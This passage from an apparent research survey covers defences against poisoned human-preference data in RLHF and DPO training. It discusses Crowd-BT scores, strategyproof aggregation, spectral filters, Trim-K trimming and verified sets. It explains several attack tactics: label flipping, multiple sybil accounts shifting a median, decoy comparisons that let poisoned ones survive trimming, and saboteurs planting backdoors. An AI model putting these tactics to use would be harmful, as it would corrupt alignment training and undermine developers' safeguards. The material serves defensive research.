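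However, none of these spammers built up a good record first. An annotator who always inverts the answer even helps a model that can reverse labels. Without added spammers, the best model with scores ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, and plain Bradley–Terry ordered 79.01%. A developer who faces only disguised attackers may therefore gain little from the scores.

Like RW-DPO, Crowd-BT fits the labels equally well if all its estimates are reversed, so the labels alone can't determine which group of annotators is reliable. Shejole and colleagues note that Crowd-BT needs questions with known answers to set the annotators' initial scores. Without these questions, an attacker whose accounts dominate the early fit could push honest annotators' scores below one half, and the model would then learn the opposite of what they said.

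### Why honest minorities get low scores

An annotator can get a low score even without an attack. Suppose Crowd-BT has learned the majority's taste, and the rewards in every pair differ by 2. A typical annotator then picks the response with the higher reward 88% of the time. The table shows the scores of four honest annotators who are equally consistent but have different tastes.

| Annotator's taste | Labels that match the model's favourite | Score η | Effect of the labels |
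|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the majority's | 88% | 1.0 | full |
| Opposite on one topic in five | 73% | 0.8 | reduced |
| Opposite on half of the topics | 50% | 0.5 | none |
| Opposite on everything | 12% | 0.0 | reversed |

The annotator with unusual taste on one topic loses the most influence on the labels that express that taste. When this person chooses the response that the model scores lower, the label has a gradient weight of 0.23, compared with 0.88 under plain Bradley–Terry. An attacker who told the truth on four topics and lied on the fifth could produce the same labels, so no score based on labels alone can distinguish the attacker from the honest annotator.

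*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) reports that Crowd-BT can't recognise systematically biased annotators and treats them as random, which is the third row's problem from the developer's point of view. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) takes a very low score to mean that an annotator is poorly informed or malicious, because their answers oppose "the majority (truth)". That interpretation is reasonable for questions about age, but not for matters of taste, where opposing the majority doesn't make an answer wrong.

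Preference data contain a lot of this kind of disagreement. As the MultiPref figures showed, even screened experts often prefer different responses, and much of the disagreement is about matters such as verbosity, where people may well have stable tastes. If so, the same people would often be in the minority, and their scores would fall. But the figures count disagreements per item, so we can't tell from them how many annotators would get a low score.

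Researchers have noticed the same problem in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own private data and send only model updates to a server. The server may filter out unusual updates to stop malicious devices. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) argue in *FLARE* that such filters can penalize honest devices with rare data, because their updates also look unusual. They propose a reputation score that gradually reduces a suspicious device's influence instead of excluding it immediately, although devices whose scores fall below a threshold still lose all influence.

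### Annotators who exaggerate to get their way

Some annotators may misreport their true preferences because they expect this to bring the final model closer to what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such annotators in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each of k annotators labels n fixed pairs and has a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. A strategic annotator picks false weights and labels the pairs as someone with those weights would. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across all annotators' true preferences.

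One of their examples has two annotators and two responses. The first annotator cares only about feature 1, and the second only about feature 2. Response a has 0.5 units of each feature, and response b has 0.75 units of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both annotators are truthful, a wins with an average reward of 0.5, against 0.375 for b. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, they cancel the second annotator's preference for feature 2 and b wins. The first annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

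A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that existing methods aren't strategyproof, and that one strategic annotator can make one method's result almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof draws on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

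Their own method settles for approximate protection:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each annotator's labels, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across annotators for each feature.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first reports −5 instead of 0.2, the mean drops from 0.54 to −0.5, but the median stays at 0.5. The annotator gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median depends only on whether each report is above or below it.

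The remaining gain from lying is at most of order κ√(d/n), leaving out logarithms, where κ is larger when the annotator's pairs reveal less about the policies the model could adopt. It shrinks as each person labels more pairs. If everyone is truthful, the loss in average reward is at most of order

√(d/k) + k·κ*·√(d/n)

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy alone. The method therefore needs many annotators and very many labels from each. With 10 features, 1,000 annotators, and all constants and coverage factors set to 1, the first term is 0.1. Bringing the second down to 0.1 as well would take a billion comparisons per annotator. The true loss may be far smaller than this bound, but the paper includes no experiments. The theory also assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which is unrealistic for text, where more detail usually means more words.

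The median also discards information about how strongly people feel. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the mean is −0.34 but the median is 0.1. The method would promote something that does more harm than good by the annotators' own standards. The error bound relies on the median approaching the mean as annotators are added, which doesn't happen in a population divided like this. A strongly felt minority view can therefore have no effect even though the method rejects no honest labels.

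### Strategic annotators and saboteurs

The strategic annotators in this theory are much more limited than the adaptive adversary. They can't rewrite prompts or responses, and their labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model for some set of weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately exclude annotators who draw an honest label and then flip it. The adaptive adversary can flip any labels within the budget, whether or not the resulting labels resemble one person's preferences.

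A strategic annotator lies only if the final model will suit them better, so a guarantee that lying won't help them should stop them from lying. A saboteur may want to damage the model or plant a backdoor, and would lie despite that guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only one annotator at a time, but an attacker may control several accounts. In the example with five honest annotators, two extra accounts that report −5 lower the median from 0.5 to 0.4, four lower it to 0.2, and five can lower it below every honest annotator's weight. Because each account counts equally, an attacker who can open accounts freely has more to gain from adding accounts than from exaggerating on a single one.

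## Rules that limit the loss of honest feedback

Any rule that rejects comparisons will sometimes reject honest ones. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad, treats these mistakes as if the attacker had made them. Suppose an attacker has corrupted 200 of 10,000 comparisons, and a filter wrongly drops 150 honest ones. The attacker could have caused the same loss by deleting those 150 directly, so an estimator that tolerates 350 bad changes will still work. In general, wrongly dropping k comparisons does no more harm than letting the attacker delete k more.

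This accounting helps only if k is bounded whatever the attacker does. The rule in the local-majority example, which dropped every label with a fitted probability below 1/3, has no such bound. An attacker could make it drop 90 of the 100 honest comparisons in one slice, then do the same in other slices. Some filters come with a proof that k stays small.

### Filtering by variance

The standard example is a filter for estimating a mean. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain that estimating a mean is hard when each point has many features, because outliers can move the mean a long way even if none looks unusual on its own. Taking the median of each feature separately doesn't solve the problem, because with d features the error can be as large as ε√d, where ε is the share of points that are corrupted.

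The spectral filter detects outliers by their joint effect, because outliers that shift the mean a lot also add variance. If a share ε of the points lies a distance D from the rest in one direction, they shift the mean by about εD and add about εD² to the variance in that direction. For example, 5% of the points at a distance of 10 shift the mean by 0.5 and raise the variance by nearly 5.

University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) gives a version for honest points whose variance is at most 2 in every direction:

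1. Give every point the same weight.
2. Find the direction in which the weighted points vary most. If the variance there is at most 11, stop and return the weighted mean.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the weighted mean along that direction.
4. Multiply each point's weight by 1 − (its score / the highest score), and return to step 2.

In step 4, a group of points loses weight in proportion to its contribution to the variance. Honest points contribute at most 2, plus a term for how far the attacker has moved the mean. The lecture proves that their contribution is less than half of the total whenever the variance exceeds 11 and ε is at most 10%, so each pass removes more corrupted weight than honest weight. Corrupted points hold only a share ε of the weight, so honest points lose less than ε over the whole run. The final estimate therefore has to tolerate at most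 2ε instead of ε, and its error is of order √ε.

Other versions remove whole points using a random threshold, and the same guarantee holds on average. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) tracks the number of corrupted points still present plus the number of honest points removed, and finds that each filtering step lowers this sum on average. If the sum starts at εn, the chance that it ever reaches 3εn is at most one in three.

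Honest data have this protection only because the filter ignores small distortions. According to other University of Washington notes, if a developer wants a more accurate mean and has to act on variance barely above normal, the simple filter can remove much more weight from good points than from bad ones.

### Whether varied preferences meet the assumption

Limiting the loss of honest feedback requires some assumption about the honest data. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example in which a share ε of the honest points carries all the information about the mean, so an attacker who can corrupt a share ε of the data can erase that information. Honest feedback on a rare kind of prompt is vulnerable in much the same way.

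The spectral filter relies on honest points not varying too much in any direction. Preference data meet this condition in a weak sense, because features of bounded length have bounded variance however much people disagree. But the developer has to set the variance limit high enough for the direction in which honest data vary most, and an attack on a small slice of the data can stay below that limit.

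The filter can also harm a slice when it acts. The earlier dataset has 10,000 honest comparisons, including a slice of 100 in which 90 labels favour A and 10 favour B. A feature specific to this slice equals +1 for an A label, −1 for a B label and 0 for every comparison outside the slice. At the start of training, when all margins are zero, these values are proportional to the gradients that a filter would examine. The feature's variance over the honest data is about 0.01. Suppose the developer sets the limit at 5.5 times that variance, the same ratio as 11 to 2 in the lecture.

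For simplicity, the example assumes that the filter measures distance exactly along this feature. An attacker who adds 200 labels for B only triples the variance, so the filter does nothing. If the attacker adds 500, the filter makes one pass.

| | Mean of the feature | A's share in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Honest data | 0.008 | 90% |
| After the attack, no filter | −0.040 | 15% |
| After the attack, with the filter | −0.008 | 0% |

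The filter removes a total weight of 426 from the corrupted comparisons and about 113 from the honest ones, as the theory requires. The mean moves closer to the truth. But because the attack has pulled the mean toward B, the labels for A lie slightly further from it than the labels for B, so they get the highest score and lose all their weight. A filter with a proven limit on honest losses can still remove every majority label in a slice, because the limit applies to the whole dataset and not to each slice.

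University of Washington notes on learning models describe applying this kind of filter repeatedly. Each pass either certifies the current average or removes more bad points than good ones. This guarantee also counts points across the whole dataset, so the filter could still remove mostly honest feedback from a small slice.

### Trim-K ignores the labels

Trim-K Robust-DPO, the defence by Yang and colleagues, avoids swamping by label flips because it never uses the labels to decide what to remove. In a log-linear model, a flip shifts a comparison's gradient by the constant vector βv, where v is the difference in features between the two responses. Trim-K scores each comparison by the length of that shift:

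s = β‖v‖

A flip turns v into −v, which has the same length, so the score doesn't change. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute s for each of the N comparisons.
2. Sort the scores and remove the K comparisons with the highest ones.
3. Train DPO on the other N − K.

K must be at least the number of flips, so the developer again needs an upper bound on the contamination. Scoring and sorting happen once, before training, and take little compute.

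A label-flipping attacker can't change which comparisons Trim-K removes. In the local-majority example, flipping 57 labels for A caused a rule to reject the remaining 33. Trim-K wouldn't single out those 33, because its score doesn't depend on agreement with the majority. It also wouldn't restore the flipped labels, so A would stay at about 33%.

Trim-K removes K comparisons even if nobody has attacked, and it picks those whose responses differ most in their features. These may be especially informative. For instance, a refusal probably differs a lot from a harmful answer, so Trim-K could remove a disproportionate share of safety comparisons. That would be a serious loss, because clean safety comparisons suppressed a backdoor in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

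### What the Trim-K theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues compare the gradient after an attack and trimming with the gradient of DPO on the full clean dataset. The distance between the two is at most

clean bias + K·δ/(N − K)

where δ is the highest score among the comparisons that remain. The second term covers the surviving attack: at most K flips survive, and each shifts the sum of the gradients by at most δ. The clean bias is the error that trimming would cause even if every label were honest. At any point in training, it equals

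(K/N) · ‖average gradient of the kept comparisons − average gradient of the removed ones‖

with both averages taken on clean labels, and the theorem uses its largest value over the region where training takes place.

If S is the sum of the K highest scores, the clean bias is at most (K·δ + S)/N. Without any defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N. If the developer knows only the scores, Trim-K's guarantee is therefore never better than the guarantee without a defence. Trimming provably helps only if the removed honest comparisons would have moved the model in roughly the same direction as the kept ones.

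A second theorem turns the gradient bound into a limit on how far the trained parameters can move. It divides the bound by μ, the minimum curvature of the loss in the training region. Because μ may be very small, which would make the limit loose, Yang and colleagues also test versions with a quadratic penalty of strength λ for moving away from the reference model. The penalty raises the divisor to μ + λ but adds a bias of up to λR, where R is the radius of the training region.

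Soft-Trim-K keeps the same ranking but reduces weights instead of removing comparisons. With ranks running from 1 for the highest score, a comparison in the top K gets the weight

exp( −(K + 1 − rank)/τ )

and every other comparison keeps a weight of 1. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top comparison's weight is 0.09, and the weight rises almost to 1 at the cutoff. Together the 48,000 comparisons keep about 38% of their original weight.

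### When the attacker writes the responses

The theorem requires the prompts and responses to stay fixed. An attacker who writes them chooses v, and with it the score.

Suppose K is 100 and the attacker adds 100 comparisons. Sixty are decoys with wildly different responses, so Trim-K removes them along with the 40 highest-scoring honest comparisons. The attacker's other 40 comparisons survive because they score just below those honest ones. Without the decoys, Trim-K would have removed the 100 highest-scoring honest comparisons, and the attacker's 40 would have needed lower scores to survive. The decoys therefore let the attacker's surviving comparisons influence the model more.

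This effect, called masking, reduces the number of honest comparisons lost. For a fixed K, no attacker can make Trim-K remove more than K honest comparisons, but an attacker who rewrites responses may influence which ones it removes.

Scores computed before training can also go out of date, because v changes as a neural network trains. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained a small network on frozen features and recomputed the scores every 500 steps. With the quadratic penalty, this lowered Trim-K's divergence from the clean policy from 0.115 to 0.106. But the recomputed scores depend on a model that has learned from the flipped labels, so the attacker may regain some influence over what Trim-K removes.

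### Trim-K in tests

The main tests of Trim-K are the SHP experiments described earlier, with K set to 48,000, the number of flips. The table again shows KL divergences from the clean policy, adding trimming and several methods that keep every comparison. WDPO and KLDPO are versions of DPO designed for changes in the population that gives the feedback.

| Method | No flips, K = 48,000 where it applies | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
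|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | – | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | – | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons with the highest scores. It removed all the flips, so the remaining divergence, 0.018, was the same as after trimming clean data. An attacker who knew about Trim-K would avoid those comparisons.

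Under the targeted attack, trimming alone did slightly worse than plain DPO. With the penalty, trimming lowered the divergence by 9.3% compared with DPO under the same penalty, and Soft-Trim-K lowered it by 4.9%. Most of the improvement over plain DPO came from the penalty, which does not reject any feedback.

KLDPO did slightly better still under the targeted attack, even though it gives *more* weight to comparisons with an above-average loss, which is the opposite of outlier rejection. WDPO did best. Both methods are stable, but they end up about as far from the clean policy without an attack as with one.

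To check whether the scores mattered, Yang and colleagues compared Trim-K with random removal of the same number of comparisons, using the penalty in both cases. Random removal gave a divergence 0.009 higher than Trim-K under the targeted attack and 0.009 lower on clean data. The clean-data result supports the suspicion that honest comparisons with high scores are more useful than average.

Smaller attacks make trimming harder to justify. The next table shows targeted attacks on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. UltraFeedback-Binarized contains pairs scored by AI. The divergence in this table covers only two responses per prompt, so its values aren't comparable with those above.

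| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 20% | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Anthropic HH | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic HH | 20% | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 20% | 0.049 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

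With 5% of labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty moved the model at least twice as far from the clean policy as the attack did without any defense. With 20% flipped, the penalty clearly helped, but trimming made almost no further difference.

Misjudging K had little effect once the penalty was in place. Yang and colleagues kept the true flip rate at 20% and varied K from 0 to 32% of the data. With the penalty, the divergence on SHP fell from 0.039 to 0.036 as K rose. Without it, the divergence rose from 0.074 to 0.089 on SHP and from 0.082 to 0.110 on Anthropic HH. They also chose K by comparing each result with the clean policy, which no real developer has. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice in eight of nine runs was to remove nothing. The formal guarantee still fails whenever K is below the true number of flips.

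### Other remedies for the local-majority attack

The same slice of 100 comparisons is useful for testing other remedies. The table shows A's share after training when the attacker adds 0, 20 or 200 labels for B. The cap is the one from R3M, with λ = 0.3. The trusted reference uses the true 90–10 split and drops any label whose probability under that split is below 1/3.

| Rule | None added | 20 added | 200 added | Tested on preference data |
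|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every label at full weight | 90% | 75% | 30% | yes |
| Reject labels below 1/3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | similar rules |
| Cap the weight at 0.3 | 97% | 90% | 13% | yes, against other attacks |
| Reject labels below 1/3, trusted reference | 100% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Reject labels below 1/3, at most 5% of the slice | 95% | 79% | 26% | no |

Capping avoids the complete loss of A that rejection causes. With 200 labels added, each of the 90 labels for A has a weight of 0.3, and together they balance the 210 labels for B when A's share is 90 × 0.3 / 210, or 13%. Ordinary training gives A 30%, because it doesn't have a cap that reduces the weight of the outvoted labels most. With no attack, the cap also shrinks the honest minority's share from 10% to about 3%.

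#### A small verified set

Only the trusted reference keeps A ahead after the large attack. A developer could approximate it with comparisons from annotators it trusts. Ten verified comparisons in this slice would lead the rule to reject B about 99% of the time. Covering 100 such slices would take 1,000 verified comparisons.

The reference protects the majority but not the ten people who sincerely preferred B. It also fails on closely divided topics. If the honest split were 60–40, labels for B would have a probability of 40%, and the rule would keep all of them, including the attacker's. Once the attacker had added 200 labels for B, A's share would be 20%. The developer might do better to use the verified set to compare whole splits. If six of ten trusted annotators chose A in a slice where the data showed 20%, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance would be under 1%. The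 developer could then collect more labels for that slice without having to judge individual labels.

The closest experiments are on images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) used a small set of verified examples, some clean and some poisoned, to find altered images with correct labels. In attacks that needed no trigger, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Even coverage of the classes by the verified clean examples mattered more than their number. This suggests spreading verified comparisons across topics in preference data, though Han and colleagues did not test that.

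A few bad examples in the verified set can badly weaken such a defence. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *META-SIFT* that one poisoned image among 100 trusted ones cut a detector's success from 99.95% to 3.11%. A method for training on mislabelled data was much less fragile: with 20 wrong labels among 100 trusted examples, its accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, still above the 70% achieved without a defence. Preference labels are closer to this second case, but the experiment flipped training labels at random.

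#### Limits per slice and human review

A limit on removals applies the deletion accounting to each slice separately. If a rule can remove at most 5% of a slice, it can add at most 5% to the attacker's deletions there. In the example, the limit keeps A at 26% instead of 0%, but it doesn't undo the attack. The limit also makes the rule less effective against the small attack, where the rule can remove only 6 of the 30 labels for B.

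The developer also has to define the slices in advance. An attacker could write prompts that fall into an unusual slice or spread them over several. Zeng and colleagues used a related method, selecting the least suspicious images from each class to form a balanced clean set. That prevents a filter from dropping a whole class, but image classes are much easier to define than topics or groups of annotators.

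Human reviewers could check the comparisons that a rule flags and keep the honest ones. In the attack with 200 additions, the rule flags the 90 labels for A. If reviewers kept all 90, A's share would be 30%, compared with 90% before the attack. The attacker's labels would remain in the data because the rule didn't flag them for review.

Reviewers also need a criterion other than whether they agree with a label. A reviewer with typical tastes who restored only labels they agreed with would restore an honest label for A 90% of the time and an honest label for B only 10% of the time. It would be safer to check where a label came from or to collect fresh labels from other people. At the 20% filtering rate that ROPO uses, reviewing every filtered label in a dataset of 200,000 comparisons would require 40,000 reviews.

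Zeng and colleagues found that people were much better than automated methods at spotting images with changed labels, though they still missed many. When the attacker changed only the images, people did little better than chance. Both kinds of change seem harder to spot in preference data, because there may be no correct label and an attacker who writes the responses can make an honest-looking choice serve another purpose. Having people review comparisons flagged during an attack is still only a proposal.

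### Certificates when feedback keeps arriving

Many developers update a model repeatedly as users rate its answers, which lets an attacker watch the model and adjust the attack. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on the damage any such attacker can do. In their setup, each new data point comes from the attacker with probability ε, and the attacker sees the model's whole history before choosing that point.

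Their certificate uses a function λ(θ) of the model's parameters θ, which works like the balance of an account. Each update changes the balance, but over a long run the changes average out to zero. The attacker's average gain therefore can't exceed the largest possible value of

gain at θ + expected balance after the update − balance at θ

over all parameters and all data points the attacker may submit. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, and Bose and colleagues search for a quadratic function that makes it as low as possible.

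They use the limit to choose how much regularization or random noise to add during training. Neither method rejects any feedback, so an attacker can't use it to get honest feedback discarded. However, both make the model less accurate when nobody attacks, and the developer needs similar datasets beforehand to tune the settings.

So far the certificates cover only mean estimation and linear classifiers. Bose and colleagues also trained a linear reward model on features from the language model BERT and human scores for helpfulness and correctness from HelpSteer. The feedback is real, but it consists of numerical scores, not comparisons. In the experiments, the attacker's target had the same distribution as the ordinary data. In principle, the target could be a single slice, which would give the local guarantee that the spectral filter lacks.

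*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues) proposes asking for each comparison m times. The method assumes the attacker can change at most C of the m answers, and raises the average answer slightly to allow for this. It provably learns a nearly optimal policy without rejecting any answers, if the developer knows C and makes m large enough.

With the settings used for a simulated grid world, the required number of repetitions, m, is about 8 trillion, and the attacker changes about 5 million answers (C), or roughly one in 1.6 million. The algorithm recovered the right behaviour in that test, but its guarantee falls far short of covering an attacker who controls even 1% of the answers.
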